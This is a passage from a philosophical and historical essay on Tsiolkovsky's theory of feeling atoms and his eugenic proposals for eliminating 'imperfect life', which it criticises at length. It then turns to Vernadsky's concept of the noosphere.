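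Tsiolkovsky placed machines on this scale too. In *Theorems of Life* he described an animal as a mechanism combined with chemical activity. The chemistry produces feeling, and the mechanism allows the animal to show it. A bacterium has rich chemistry and almost no mechanism, so it may feel something without being able to express it. A calculating machine has a mechanism but lacks the chemical reactions, and he concluded that "the life of a machine is weak". He also thought the machines of his day were very crude, and ranked a mosquito above the most intricate of them. Engineers could in principle build less crude machines, but better gears or circuits would not supply the chemistry. He gave no argument, however, that only animal-like chemistry can produce strong feeling. His distinction also implies that a machine with a good enough mechanism might show every outward sign of feeling while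 feeling very little, which matters for judging artificial minds by their behaviour.

### The journey of one atom

We can follow a single carbon atom starting in the Sun, since Tsiolkovsky thought the planets had separated from it. (Astronomers now think that the Sun and planets formed together from one cloud, but the argument works equally well with an older star.) For Tsiolkovsky, the Sun has no complex mechanism, only the "disorganized, primitive" life of separate particles. The atom feels next to nothing there, and no time passes for it.

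Much later the atom lies in a piece of limestone. Tsiolkovsky described an atom in inorganic matter as a sleepy traveller in a desert without landmarks. The atom doesn't notice the three hundred million years that pass. Then the rock dissolves, the carbon reaches the air and a blade of grass takes it up. The atom still has nothing to notice, because life in a plant borders on non-existence.

When a mouse eats the grass, the atom reaches the animal's brain, where it shares the mouse's hunger, warmth in the nest and alarm at an owl. The atom would experience very little in the mouse's fur. A mouse has hardly any idea of the past or future and none of its own birth or death. In Tsiolkovsky's account, such an animal is aware only of being alive, as though it were immortal.

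The mouse breathes out the carbon atom, wheat absorbs it, and somebody eats the bread. As soon as the atom enters this person's brain, it seems to remember a childhood it was not there for, because memory is a structure in the brain that affects whatever atoms are present. The atom also expects an old age and a death. After a few days or months it leaves without the person noticing, and a new atom takes over the same memories and expectations.

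### One continuous life, without memory

Enormous stretches of time separate these stays in living brains, but Tsiolkovsky argued that the atom doesn't experience them. In *Monism* he distinguished absolute time, which a being that never slept or died would observe, from subjective time, which an organism experiences. An outside clock would measure both the atom's periods of feeling and the gaps between them, while the atom experiences only the periods of feeling. For the atom, each life begins as soon as the previous one ends. He asked his readers whether they had been weary of the millions of years before they were born. Since he also thought that matter mixes for ever and that every particle eventually lives, he concluded that each atom has one unbroken life with no beginning or end. In *Cosmic Philosophy* he added that it has this life "of course, without memory of the past".

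Tsiolkovsky is surely right that a gap without any feeling cannot seem long, but his panpsychism does not allow such a gap. His argument from removing atoms one at a time works only if a lone atom still feels something, while subjective continuity requires that an atom in a rock feel nothing. He tried to keep both claims by calling the feeling too small to count. But suppose an atom in limestone feels a billionth as much as one in a human brain, and stays in the rock for three hundred million years. If feeling adds up over time, the total equals about four months' worth in a brain, which may be longer than the atom ever spent in one.

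The endless series of lives also depends on an endless universe. Tsiolkovsky reasoned that nature must renew suns, because if they went out for good, none would still be shining after an infinite past. This is a good argument if the past is infinite. Cosmologists now think the universe has been expanding from a hot, dense state for about 13.8 billion years, and most expect star formation to stop eventually, in which case an atom may have a last life.

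### The self as an illusion, and death as harmless

Tsiolkovsky concluded that people hold two false beliefs about themselves. The first is that they have lived in their bodies since birth, though the matter that feels has changed many times. The second is that one being lives in each body. He compared the first to the belief that the stars move round the Earth, and the second to the French king's belief that he was the state. An animal needs a single will, as a country needs a single government, because two wills would obstruct each other. This single will makes the animal seem to be one being when it is a union of very many.

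In this view, death is only the break-up of a union of atoms. The atoms separate, pass through an interval they do not feel, and join other unions. Tsiolkovsky added that fear of a painful death is misplaced, because the atoms now in a person's body will have left before the person dies, and other atoms will suffer the pain.

That last consolation is weak even if the theory is true. Some atoms will be in the brain at death, and their pain will be as bad as anyone's. By the same reasoning, nobody should look forward to next summer or save for old age, since other atoms will enjoy the results. Not all the atoms leave, either. In this century, researchers have used traces of carbon from nuclear tests to date the DNA in human brain cells, and found that most neurons in the cortex are as old as the person. Much of the carbon in their DNA probably stays there until the person dies.

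Tsiolkovsky also called death harmless because he believed the next life would be better than this one. He claimed that an atom which leaves an animal will probably not enter another for several hundred million years, by which time only useful plants and higher beings will inhabit the Earth. The figure looks far too high. A person breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, so eight billion people pass about 8 × 10¹¹ kilograms of carbon through their bodies each year, out of about 4 × 10¹⁶ kilograms in circulation. An average carbon atom in circulation therefore passes through a human being about once every fifty thousand years, and through some other animal, most likely a small one in the sea, much sooner. Atoms that end up in rock may wait as long as Tsiolkovsky supposed, but many others will not. The quality of the next life depends on the condition of the whole living world,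 and Tsiolkovsky based his ethics on this.

Even a happy next life would not replace everything that death takes away. A woman who dies before her children grow up loses their company, and her atoms' later happiness has nothing to do with her children. Tsiolkovsky accepted this, writing in *Cosmic Philosophy* that the dead lose their whole past and that kinship "has no meaning beyond the grave". Fedorov would have seen that loss as the disaster. Tsiolkovsky thought people gain by exchanging a wretched life for a great one, but this assumes that the same person lives both lives.

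### Does the atom feel, or the union?

Tsiolkovsky was inconsistent about whether a mouse's feelings belong to the whole animal or to its parts. In *Theorems of Life*, the atoms, molecules, cells and whole animal all feel, each in its own way, and a bird's feeling travels with the bird. In *Citizens of the Universe*, only the primitive atom has a single "Self", and everything larger is an alliance of atoms. In *The Wandering of Atoms*, he compared the atoms in a brain to spectators who forget their own lives because they are absorbed in the same play.

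Tsiolkovsky's consolation about death depends on whether the mouse as a whole feels or only its atoms do. If the mouse as a whole feels, a subject of experience ceases to exist when it dies, whatever its atoms do afterwards. Death would be harmless only if atoms alone have experiences, as in the comparison with the theatre.

Present-day panpsychists face a closely related difficulty, which William James described in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If twelve men each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody is thinking the whole sentence, however hard they concentrate or however closely they are packed together. Likewise, if every particle in a head has a tiny feeling, it is unclear how these feelings could add up to one person seeing a room and hearing a voice in it. William Seager named this the "combination problem" in 1995.

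The theatre analogy avoids James's difficulty, because no feelings have to combine when every atom experiences the whole play. But a human brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, and each of them would feel every headache. It is also hard to see how each atom could receive the whole play. Spectators all face one stage, whereas an atom is affected almost entirely by its neighbours, and an atom in the part of the brain that handles sight has different neighbours from one in the part that handles hearing. The gramophone analogy offers a possible reply, since a single diaphragm that only moves in and out can carry the sound of an orchestra. But it does so over time, and a listener has to retain and sort the vibrations to hear violins. Tsiolkovsky's atom has no memory, so it can't do this. His remarks about control don't help either, because a general can command an army without the army having feelings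 of its own.

Philosophers have proposed several better answers to James. Philip Goff has suggested that a special relation, "phenomenal bonding", joins small subjects into a larger one. We know nothing else about this relation, so the suggestion mostly names the missing explanation. Hedda Hassel Mørch has defended fusion, in which small subjects merge into a new one and stop existing separately. This deals directly with James's twelve men, since they would become a single subject, but it would be surprising if particles lost their separate experience on entering a brain while obeying the same physical laws as before. David Chalmers has explored the possibility that particles have no experience, only simpler properties that produce experience in the right combination. Cosmopsychists start instead with a conscious universe, and then have to explain how it divides into separate people.

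Fusion is probably the most promising of these replies for someone who wants particles to feel, but it does not support Tsiolkovsky's view. A person's experiences would belong to the merged subject, which would end when the brain stopped working. On Chalmers's proposal, atoms would never feel at all, and cosmopsychism would make the universe immortal without making any atom immortal. Goff's bonding could leave the atoms with feelings of their own, but these would not be the person's. A panpsychist can therefore solve the combination problem and still believe that a person ends at death.

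### Whose life comes next?

Even if atoms have experiences, the atom in the mouse and the atom in the baker's brain share no memories, so Tsiolkovsky had to explain why the two lives belong to one subject. His answer was that it is the same atom in both. John Locke had rejected this kind of answer in the 1690s. He wrote that a man might have the very soul that once lived in Nestor at the siege of Troy, but if he has no consciousness of anything Nestor did, he is not the same person as Nestor. Locke added that sharing a particle of matter with Nestor would not make him the same person either.

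Perhaps a subject can survive complete forgetting. Bernard Williams pointed out in "The Self and the Future" (1970) that someone who learns he will be tortured tomorrow is not much comforted to hear that he will lose his memory first. In Williams's example, though, the same brain suffers. Tsiolkovsky's atom contributes nothing to the life it joins, since he insisted that it is passive and that the brain supplies every memory and desire. If someone swapped the mouse's atom for an identical one on its way to the baker, neither life would differ. In *New Ethics* Tsiolkovsky described the "I", without any properties, as an atom in inorganic matter. It is difficult to see why anyone should care what happens to such a self.

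Physics also gives reason to doubt that a particle keeps its identity. Two coins placed at random in two boxes have four possible arrangements, two of which have one coin in each box. Two identical bosons, a type of particle, have only three, because exchanging them does not produce a new arrangement. Experiments confirm this way of counting. Many physicists and philosophers infer that such particles have no individual identity beyond their properties, so that when two of them meet and part, there may be no fact about which is which. This inference is open to dispute, since in David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics every particle follows a definite path. In practice, one can also follow a carbon atom that stays in place in a cold stone. The difficulty is greatest for lighter particles, such as the electrons in a molecule, and Tsiolkovsky expected his true atom to be smaller than hydrogen.

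Tsiolkovsky was not sure that his true atom, an indivisible particle, exists. In *Citizens of the Universe* he asked whether there is any such particle and answered, "Hardly so." By 1935 he was calling the hydrogen atom infinitely complex, because it had taken an infinite time to form. But if a single self exists only in an indivisible particle, and no particle is indivisible, then there are no single selves, so none can be immortal. In *The Wandering of Atoms* he replied that atoms break up and later form again, and that their essence never perishes. However, if the parts of a broken atom go into several new ones, his theory gives no way to decide which of them continues its life.

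## Tsiolkovsky's case for eliminating imperfect life

Tsiolkovsky concluded from his theory of feeling atoms that intelligent beings should rid the universe of "imperfect life", meaning life with too much suffering or weakness and too little reason. He counted nearly all life on Earth as imperfect, including present-day humans. His proposals ranged from killing whole populations of animals to stopping some people from having children, and he never arranged them into one consistent programme.

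### The emptied planets

The most drastic passage is in "Cosmic Philosophy" (1935), where Tsiolkovsky reasoned that stars differ greatly in age, so some planets must have had intelligent life for billions of years longer than Earth. Their inhabitants remember the pains of their own evolution and want to spare others the same. When they visit a young world with only primitive animals, they destroy the animals with as little suffering as possible and settle the planet with their own "perfect breed". He asked whether this was cruel, and answered that the animals would otherwise go on killing one another for millions of years. He thought it "millions of times better" for the visitors to end this in a few years or even days and for happy, intelligent beings to take over.

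Tsiolkovsky presented this as a fact about other planets and gave humans no instructions, but he plainly approved. He also expected that within a billion years nothing as imperfect as modern plants, animals and people would be left on Earth.

Earth posed a difficulty for this argument, since it is full of suffering and advanced beings have not eliminated its life. Tsiolkovsky explained that even perfect populations sometimes degenerate and need fresh stock, and that a planet which develops late may bear better "fruits" than older ones. In his account, the advanced beings therefore leave a few promising planets alone, including Earth. He considered the suffering on these planets imperceptible in the happiness of the whole cosmos, like a speck of dust on a field of snow.

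He had no independent evidence for this exception, without which the only inhabited planet anyone has observed would count against his theory. Earth's survival is weak evidence against the theory, though, because people could only find themselves on a planet that nobody had emptied. A stronger objection is that if nearly all life is perfect, as he claimed, it is an extraordinary coincidence that we are living some of the rare wretched lives. Philosophers disagree about how much such coincidences prove, but this one should have troubled him.

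The exception also weakens his ethics. Hagemeister quotes him demanding, in *Scientific Ethics* (1930), that no trace of disease, suffering or irrationality remain anywhere in the universe. Five years later he accepted that people and animals on Earth should suffer so that populations elsewhere could one day repair their stock. This policy allows suffering wherever it is useful, and the people who suffer under it might reasonably object that they never agreed to it.

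### Selection and sterilisation on Earth

Tsiolkovsky usually proposed controlling who has children on Earth. In a 1918 manuscript quoted by Siddiqi, he wrote, "I do not desire to live the life of the lowest races", giving Black people and Indians as examples. He concluded that the good of every atom, even an atom in a Papuan, required these races to become extinct, along with the most imperfect individuals of every race. In a 1928 booklet, he called for a "battle" against the procreation of defective people and animals. In *Scientific Ethics*, he compared this to the work of a gardener who destroys useless weeds and grows only the best vegetables. According to Hagemeister, the weeds included all animals, most plants and people with physical or moral defects.

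Tsiolkovsky explained the method most fully in *New Ethics*, which he probably wrote in 1926. He imagined humanity seeking out its wisest member and obeying him. This man would first teach people never to kill one another, whether in war, in a fight or as a punishment. The ban would protect disabled people, thieves and murderers too. Killing a robber in self-defence would be excusable as an accident, though still not right. Higher animals would have similar protection, and insects much less. Plants and bacteria would have none, since they feel almost nothing when they die.

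Tsiolkovsky worried that the weak and the criminal, whom he thought the most fertile, would outbreed everybody else. He therefore proposed that society isolate harmful people, without revenge, and prevent them from having children. A man in isolation could keep his wife, but "a light operation" would make her infertile. A murderer's children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren would live in freedom but could not have children, though Tsiolkovsky relaxed the rule for murderers with special gifts. People would eliminate animals by keeping the sexes apart, and would destroy harmful insects and bacteria with heat or gas.

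In the same essay he wrote that nobody may force a person to do anything unless that person has broken the law, and that the law forbids only violence against others. A murderer's great-grandson has not broken this law, and neither have the people Tsiolkovsky wanted to isolate for promiscuity, polygamy or unnatural celibacy, which he classed among the greatest crimes because they spread disease and infertility. He thought losing the chance to have children was more a relief than a punishment. He also thought any imperfect person with a drop of intelligence would be glad to leave the stage, and does not seem to have considered that they might disagree.

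*Citizens of the Universe* (1933) contains a shorter and milder version of the argument. Tsiolkovsky wrote that people must eliminate everything that is bad or causes suffering, but "without cruelty to anything being destroyed". He wrote that this could be done "very easily", by stopping the imperfect from reproducing while higher beings devoted all their efforts to multiplying the perfect.

In *Scientific Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky described a perfect creature with a sealed, transparent skin and chlorophyll beneath it. It would live on sunlight and its own recycled waste, so it would never need to eat another living thing. He was sure that older planets had already produced such beings and that they were immortal. He found sexual reproduction "humiliating", and Hagemeister reports that he wanted to replace it with artificial fertilisation or virgin birth.

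### Government by the best

Someone would have to choose the parents. In *New Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky proposed that people live in communities of no more than about a thousand, small enough for neighbours to know who lies, who is fair and who is clever. Each community would elect at least two leaders for terms of a month to a year. One would govern while the other lived in a higher community made up only of elected people, and then they would swap. The higher community would choose its own leaders in a similar way.

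Tsiolkovsky gave the lower communities the sole power to try or expel members of the higher one, because he wanted everything to depend on the people below. Nobody had to join a community, and each person had a right to a share of land on which to live independently. He admitted that his scheme contained mistakes and expected the leaders it produced to design a better one, which would produce better leaders.

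By the time he wrote "Cosmic Philosophy", Tsiolkovsky had extended the idea to the whole universe. He expected humanity to become almost a single being under one president, the best of all people in body and mind. Each solar system would have a president of higher rank, groups of solar systems would have higher ones still, and the ranks would never end. He no longer mentioned trials by the people below.

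### Eugenics in Russia

Eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by influencing who has children, was popular in many countries during Tsiolkovsky's later life. *Science of the Future* (Krementsov, 2018) describes how it developed in Russia. In 1865 the physician Vasilii Florinskii published a treatise on human perfection and degeneration, independently of Francis Galton's first writings on the subject in England. Florinskii blamed degeneration largely on inequality between classes, sexes and peoples, and recommended "mixed" marriages as a remedy. Hardly anyone noticed the treatise, and eugenics had little support in Russia before 1917.

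Eugenics grew quickly after the revolution. Within a few years, a national eugenics society had several research institutes and its own journals, and the subject appeared in university courses, novels, films and plays. Scientists wanted to advance their research and careers, while their Bolshevik patrons liked the idea that humanity could direct its own evolution. Leon Trotsky hoped to create "a higher socio-biological type". Tsiolkovsky's wish to breed better people was not especially strange in this setting.

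Tsiolkovsky ranked races and wanted to end a murderer's line after four generations. This put him closer to eugenicists in the United States, where Indiana had passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, than to those in the Soviet Union. Krementsov shows that Soviet eugenicists used much the same research methods as their colleagues abroad but took little interest in race mixing or in families they might label hereditarily unfit. Soviet institutes for the study of crime even adopted the slogan that nobody is born a criminal. A few Soviet eugenicists argued for sterilisation, but the state never adopted it.

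He didn't take his ideas from the Soviet eugenics movement either, because he had already published a booklet about breeding geniuses, *Grief and Genius*, in 1916. Siddiqi connects it with eugenic ideas then fashionable in Western Europe and America. Tsiolkovsky also kept writing about the reproduction of the perfect after the Soviet movement lost official support around 1930. The ideas of his time explain why he thought selective breeding was scientific, but he relied on his theory of atoms to argue that it was in everybody's interest, including that of the people he wanted to sterilise.

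### Why an atom would care

In *New Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky wrote that the more imperfect life reason destroys, the less of it there is and the smaller the chance that any "I" will have to live it. His argument has four steps:

1. Every atom will eventually live every kind of life that the universe contains.
2. Each atom therefore has an interest in the quality of all lives.
3. Lives full of suffering make an atom's prospects worse.
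4. Intelligent beings should therefore replace those lives with better ones.

A formula makes the argument easier to test. Tsiolkovsky never wrote one, so this is a reconstruction:

**An atom's prospect = the sum of p(i) × u(i)**

Here *i* is a kind of life, such as a mouse's or a person's. p(i) is the share of its lived time that the atom spends in lives of that kind, and these shares add up to 1. u(i) is the welfare of such a life, which is positive if the life is worth living and negative if it is worse than no life at all. Time spent in rock or gas does not count, because Tsiolkovsky believed an atom doesn't notice it. He came close to this formula when he wrote about the "percentage" of imperfection in the universe and set 100 per cent perfection as the ideal.

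In *Theorems of Life*, Tsiolkovsky compared atoms in animals to guests in hotels of very different quality. Travellers who can't choose their hotel would like the worst ones to close, but they would be just as happy if somebody renovated them. Similarly, curing a sick animal improves an atom's prospects exactly as much as replacing the animal with an equally healthy one. His conclusion that imperfect life should be eliminated therefore does not follow from his premises, and he preferred replacement because it was faster.

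He also thought that replacement harms nobody, because the atoms in the animals that the visitors destroy will later live in perfect beings. For an atom, replacement is therefore a kind of improvement. But if the one who dies is the mouse or the person, rather than the atoms, one being loses its life and another gets the benefit.

### Is it really in the atom's interest?

Tsiolkovsky presented all this as self-interest. He titled one of his 1928 booklets *Love for Oneself, or True Self-Love*. Hagemeister places him in the tradition of "rational egoism", the belief of some Russian radicals of the 1860s that people who understand their own interests will serve the common good.

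By Tsiolkovsky's own account, though, an atom would gain almost nothing from the elimination of imperfect life, because imperfect lives are already as rare as specks of dust on snow and their share in the formula is close to zero. In a passage on "scientific immortality", he even wrote that animals and imperfect humans can return only as perfect beings or as plants and similar organisms that feel no pain, which would mean that nobody's atoms risk returning to a life of suffering. In *New Ethics* he had written the opposite, that every atom lands in an imperfect world from time to time.

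Tsiolkovsky could reply that the universe stays nearly perfect only because intelligent beings keep working at it, and he did say that imperfection would spread if they stopped. But this gives each of them a reason to leave the work to the others. He noticed something similar in "Cosmic Philosophy", where he wrote that those responsible for imperialist wars will enjoy the same happy future as Galileo. He found this "unpleasant" but saw no scientific way to avoid this conclusion.

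A better reply is that matter on Earth mostly stays on Earth. Its atoms may take billions of years to reach a perfect planet, and until then their lives depend on conditions here. This makes the argument more practical, but it supports medicine and kindness to animals as much as it supports eliminating imperfect life.

### Two cases

Suppose an atom spends nine-tenths of its lived time in lives with a welfare of +9 and one-tenth in lives at −1. Its prospect is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1), which is 8. If beings at +9 replace the ones at −1, the prospect rises to 9. Tsiolkovsky had this kind of exchange in mind, with happy lives replacing miserable ones.

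If the poorer lives are instead at +8, they are very good lives, nearly as good as the best, and nobody living one wants to be rid of it. The prospect is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 8, or 8.9, and replacing the poorer lives with lives at +9 raises it to 9 again. The gain is only a tenth as large as before, but under the formula the exchange should be made for the same reason. Happy lives should therefore be eliminated as well as miserable ones, as long as somebody happier could take their place.

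The beings at +9 would not be safe for long, because Tsiolkovsky believed that individual perfection has no limit. There could always be others at +10 with the same case for eliminating them. The word "imperfect" obscures this by suggesting that something is wrong with these lives, when the formula justifies eliminating a life whenever a better one is possible.

Tsiolkovsky could have avoided the problem by allowing replacement only for lives with a value below zero. Many people who care about suffering would find that rule more attractive, but he couldn't have derived it from an atom's interests. An atom that is bound to live somewhere has a reason to prefer a life at +9 to one at +8, just as it has a reason to prefer +8 to −1.

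### Removing lives without replacing them

Tsiolkovsky usually mentioned removing imperfect life and replacing it together, though people could do one without the other. To see the difference, suppose there are a hundred units of lived time, with ninety at +9 and ten at either −1 or +8.

| What happens to the ten poorer units | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---:|---:|
| At −1, left alone | 8.0 | 800 |
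| At −1, removed | 9.0 | 810 |
| At −1, replaced by +9 | 9.0 | 900 |
| At +8, left alone | 8.9 | 890 |
| At +8, removed | 9.0 | 810 |
| At +8, replaced by +9 | 9.0 | 900 |

Someone who wants the highest average welfare can raise it by removing the less happy lives, even very happy ones, without replacing them. By this standard, the best universe could contain one blissful creature and no other life. Someone who wants the highest total welfare would object to removing ten lives at +8, because that destroys 80 units of welfare, but would still approve of replacing them with happier ones.

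The formula measures an average, and Tsiolkovsky's theory seems to commit him to it. If an atom doesn't notice the gaps between its lives, it loses nothing when an emptier universe makes them longer. Events on Earth also make no difference to its total happiness, since an endless series of mostly happy lives adds up to an infinite amount. Yet he wanted Earth's population to grow a thousandfold and then fill the solar system, and he asked what the meaning of the universe would be if living things did not fill it. These wishes suggest that he cared about the total. He probably never noticed the conflict, because replacing imperfect life raises both the average and the total.

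In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit pointed out another odd consequence of judging by averages. If everyone alive is in torment at a welfare level of −10, creating more people in torment at −9 raises the average. Tsiolkovsky would surely not have wanted that, but it would count as progress by his standard of what is good for an atom.

### Harsanyi's chooser and the separateness of persons

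The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar sum in the 1950s without any theory of matter. He imagined someone choosing between societies without knowing which person he would be in them. If he chooses rationally and is equally likely to be anyone, he will pick the society with the highest average welfare. In the formula, p(i) then becomes the probability of having a life of kind i.

Harsanyi's chooser is a device for thinking impartially. Nobody actually waits to find out who he will be, and a person who ends up with a bad life gets no other life to make up for it. Harsanyi used the device mainly to compare ways of treating a given population. It is much less clear how the chooser should judge a plan to change who exists, since he can imagine being any of the survivors but has trouble imagining being someone who was never born.

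John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up welfare in this way ignores that people are separate. A parent may take a child to the dentist because the same child will later have healthy teeth, but that reason does not justify hurting one child to give another better teeth, even if the second child gains more than the first loses.

Tsiolkovsky never had to face this objection in Rawls's form, but he had an answer to it. He could claim that the losers are compensated, which hardly anyone else who adds up welfare across lives can do. If the same atoms live both the bad lives and the good ones, destroying a suffering animal is like the visit to the dentist, because the atoms that lose a poor life will later enjoy a better one.

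The compensation reaches only the atoms, which remember nothing of the animal. A person about to die for a better successor could fairly object that his atoms' contentment does not compensate him. Parfit argued that the boundaries between persons matter less than we think, and that we might therefore give more weight to the overall sum of well-being. This is a more promising defense of Tsiolkovsky than his physics, but it only reduces the importance of the separateness of persons, and Parfit did not conclude that people are interchangeable.

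### Replaceable animals

Philosophers have discussed a smaller version of Tsiolkovsky's exchange in connection with farming. Some defenders of meat argue that killing a pig painlessly after a pleasant life causes no overall loss if an equally happy pig replaces it, and that neither pig would have existed without the demand for pork. Peter Singer accepted part of this argument in *Practical Ethics* (1979), where he thought that animals with no sense of themselves as existing over time might be "replaceable". He did not extend the argument to beings with wishes about their own future, because a new being does not fulfil the wishes of the one who died.

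Tsiolkovsky had no principled basis for making that exception, because the atoms in his theory have no wishes about the future, whether they are in a mouse or a human being. He also thought that higher beings had a duty to replace animals wherever they could, whereas Singer asked whether doing so might be acceptable when nobody is worse off.

Tom Regan objected in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that arguments like these treat animals as cups, valuable only for the pleasant or unpleasant liquid they hold. Most people who use such arguments would deny this, but Tsiolkovsky could hardly do so because he described bodies as hotels.

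Tsiolkovsky's case is strongest for wild animals. A female cod can release millions of eggs in a season, and nearly all the young that hatch soon starve or are eaten. If these young fish feel much, there may be far more misery than happiness in the sea, and it would be callous to ignore this merely because it is natural. Tsiolkovsky took the problem more seriously than most of his contemporaries.

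But his solution depends on the value of animals' lives, which nobody knows. Ending an ordinary animal's life without a replacement raises total welfare only if that life has negative value. We can't measure the welfare of a fish accurately enough to tell whether its life does, and the answer probably differs between species. Fish and insects also rank low on Tsiolkovsky's own scale of feeling, which ought to have made him less sure that nature as a whole is a disaster. This uncertainty is a reason to study animals and reduce the suffering we can identify rather than eliminate them, since extinction can't be reversed.

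### Who decides what is imperfect?

The formula requires a figure for welfare, and Tsiolkovsky tended to guess it from intelligence, strength or race. He gave no evidence that a Papuan was less happy than a schoolteacher in Kaluga. Outsiders often misjudge the lives of disabled people in the same way. In a 1999 study, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed Americans with serious disabilities, and more than half described their quality of life as good or excellent. Someone else applying Tsiolkovsky's principles might well have counted him among the imperfect because of his deafness.

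His own writings give further reasons to doubt his scheme for choosing leaders and parents. In *Evaluation of people*, Tsiolkovsky (1934) divided outstanding people into nine ranks. He put first those whom the powerful kill, such as Giordano Bruno, and near the top those whom everyone forgets until long after their death, such as Gregor Mendel. He placed people who win honours early much lower, along with conquerors and kings. So he believed that contemporaries usually fail to recognise the greatest people, yet his scheme depended on neighbours recognising them. He also noted that people in the highest ranks leave no children, so he had little reason to expect greatness to come from breeding.

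Tsiolkovsky could answer that small, honest communities would judge better than the courts and mobs of the past, and that each generation of leaders would correct the last. That is a sensible answer about elections, because voters can remove a bad leader, but a later leader can't give children to people sterilised forty years earlier. He rejected the death penalty partly because courts had mistakenly executed so many innocent and great people, and the same argument counts against sterilising their families.

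The exceptions he made support the same conclusion. He spared some murderers' family lines because of their gifts, and he thought that advanced beings spare whole planets because nobody can predict which will produce the best results. If even advanced beings can't make such predictions, a committee of villagers probably can't either.

Selection would be slow even if every person were judged correctly. Some conditions affect only people who inherit the same gene variant from both parents. If one person in 10,000 had such a condition, and doctors sterilised every affected person in every generation, reducing the rate to one in 40,000 would take about a hundred generations, or some 2,500 years. Nearly all copies of the variant are in healthy people, who would not be sterilised.

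### Killing, and not breeding

Tsiolkovsky's admirers usually show him in a gentler light. Hagemeister says that Russian popular biographies idealise him and Russian surveys of his philosophy tend to be apologetic. The introduction to the English translation of "Cosmic Philosophy" presents the essay as "science-fiction reflections". A defender can reasonably point out that he wanted to abolish war and execution, was a vegetarian, and relied on birth control in his plans for Earth. Even the passage on the "lowest races" does not mention killing. In *New Ethics* he wrote of "extinguishing" a murderer's line when he meant sterilisation, so he may have meant the same in 1918.

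Killing is importantly different from preventing births, because someone who dies loses the rest of their life, whereas a person who is never born does not exist to lose anything. But most of Tsiolkovsky's measures fall on existing people, who would undergo operations they had not chosen and, in many cases, spend their lives in isolation. That is quite different from parents deciding for themselves not to have a child who would suffer.

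His ban on killing also has a weaker basis than it first seems. He defended it by saying how much happier people would be without the fear of violent death. That is a good reason not to kill people who might foresee it, or when others might learn of it. But it does not apply to visitors who could painlessly kill a planet's inhabitants before anyone knew they were there, and nothing in the formula gives an individual a right to go on living.

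Tsiolkovsky's case for eliminating imperfect life covered people as well as animals. In "Cosmic Philosophy" he asked why the higher planets do not stop "our miserable life" and replace it with their own, and answered that Earth was too promising to waste. He never said it would be wrong to kill its people. In another short essay of 1935, "Non-resistance or struggle", he wrote that no person or people will ever agree to sink to the level of livestock, and that our treatment of animals shows what a stronger class can do to a weaker one. He was defending the poor against the rich, and he did not apply the warning to visitors from older planets.

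## Vernadsky's noosphere: thought as a geological force

Vernadsky believed that human scientific thought was changing the Earth's surface as profoundly as green plants had, and he called this new state of the planet the *noosphere*. Like Tsiolkovsky, he followed atoms as they pass in and out of living bodies, but he wanted to know how much matter living things move and how this changes the air, water and rocks, rather than what the atoms feel.

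Vernadsky's longest account of the noosphere is *Scientific Thought as a Planetary Phenomenon*, which he wrote mostly in 1936–38 and never finished. Soviet editors cut many passages, and a nearly complete text appeared only in 1991. He also wrote a short essay in 1943, which a biology journal published in Russian in 1944. It was the last work he published. His son George translated it for *The Biosphere and the Noosphere* (Vernadsky, 1945).

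### From living matter to science

Vernadsky avoided the word "life" because it brought in philosophy and religion. He used the term *living matter* for all the organisms on Earth at a given time, which a scientist can weigh and analyse without deciding what life is. Organisms take in atoms by breathing and feeding, and return them in breath, waste and dead tissue. The effect of a single organism on the planet is negligible, but together organisms have produced the oxygen in the air and most of the world's limestone.

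The *biosphere* is the part of the Earth where living matter is active. Vernadsky took the word from the Austrian geologist Eduard Suess and included in it the lower atmosphere, the oceans and roughly the top three kilometres of the land. Sunlight drives the system, since plants turn it into chemical energy that other organisms use. Living matter also changes the conditions for its own survival. *Vladimir Vernadsky and the Co-evolution of the Biosphere* (Grinevald and Rispoli, 2018) gives the example of ozone, which forms from the oxygen that plants release and shields organisms from lethal radiation.

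Living matter does all this with very little mass. Vernadsky put it at about 0.25 per cent of the biosphere's weight, and modern estimates are far lower, under two millionths of the weight of the ocean alone. But living matter can multiply very fast. If a bacterium a thousandth of a millimetre long divided every forty-five minutes and its descendants formed a chain, the chain would reach round the Earth after about forty-five divisions, in less than a day and a half. Its average speed of growth would be roughly the speed of sound. Real bacteria run out of food long before that, but Vernadsky used such limits to compare how fast different species could colonise the planet.

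Vernadsky then turned to evolution. The American geologist James Dwight Dana, who studied crustaceans on a voyage round the world in 1838–42, noticed that nervous systems had grown larger and more complex over geological time, a trend he called *cephalization*. Vernadsky traced it from crustaceans through molluscs such as the octopus to human beings. He admitted that the growth was irregular, but claimed that once brains reached a certain level of development, they never fell below it.

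That claim is false, and Dana's own crustaceans include a counterexample. *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives in crabs, descends from barnacles with more complex bodies, but the adult is little more than a sac and a network of threads with a few nerve cells. Most organisms are also still bacteria, plants and fungi, which have no brain. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that the maximum complexity of organisms would tend to rise even if evolution did not favor complexity, because the earliest organisms were about as simple as an organism can be. Oldfield and Shaw (2006), in *V.I. Vernadsky and the noosphere concept*, report that the historian of biology Georgy Levit finds little evidence that evolution was bound to produce an intelligence capable of science.

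Vernadsky could drop the claim that evolution was bound to lead to the noosphere and still show that one species now changes the planet.

For Vernadsky, the new geological force was the scientific thought of people living in society, who record what they find and pass it on, so that their knowledge builds on itself. A large brain alone is not enough, since elephants have one and have not changed the chemistry of the sea. To show how little human bodies matter by comparison, he cited the economist Lujo Brentano's calculation that everybody alive, standing on one square metre each, would not fill Lake Constance. The calculation is wrong, because the 2.3 billion people of the 1940s would have needed about four times the area of the lake. They would still have fitted into Luxembourg, however, so the point about humanity's small mass holds.

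Vernadsky admitted that he could not explain how thought moves matter. "Thought is not a form of energy," he wrote, and he credited the puzzle to the biophysicist Alfred Lotka. In the unfinished book he had come close to the opposite view by describing scientific thought as a new "cultural biogeochemical energy". A simpler answer is that thinking uses a little energy to direct a great deal more, as an engineer who opens a sluice directs the river's power without supplying it. How conscious experience fits into the physical world remains hard to explain, but Vernadsky's theory does not depend on the answer.

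### What people had already changed

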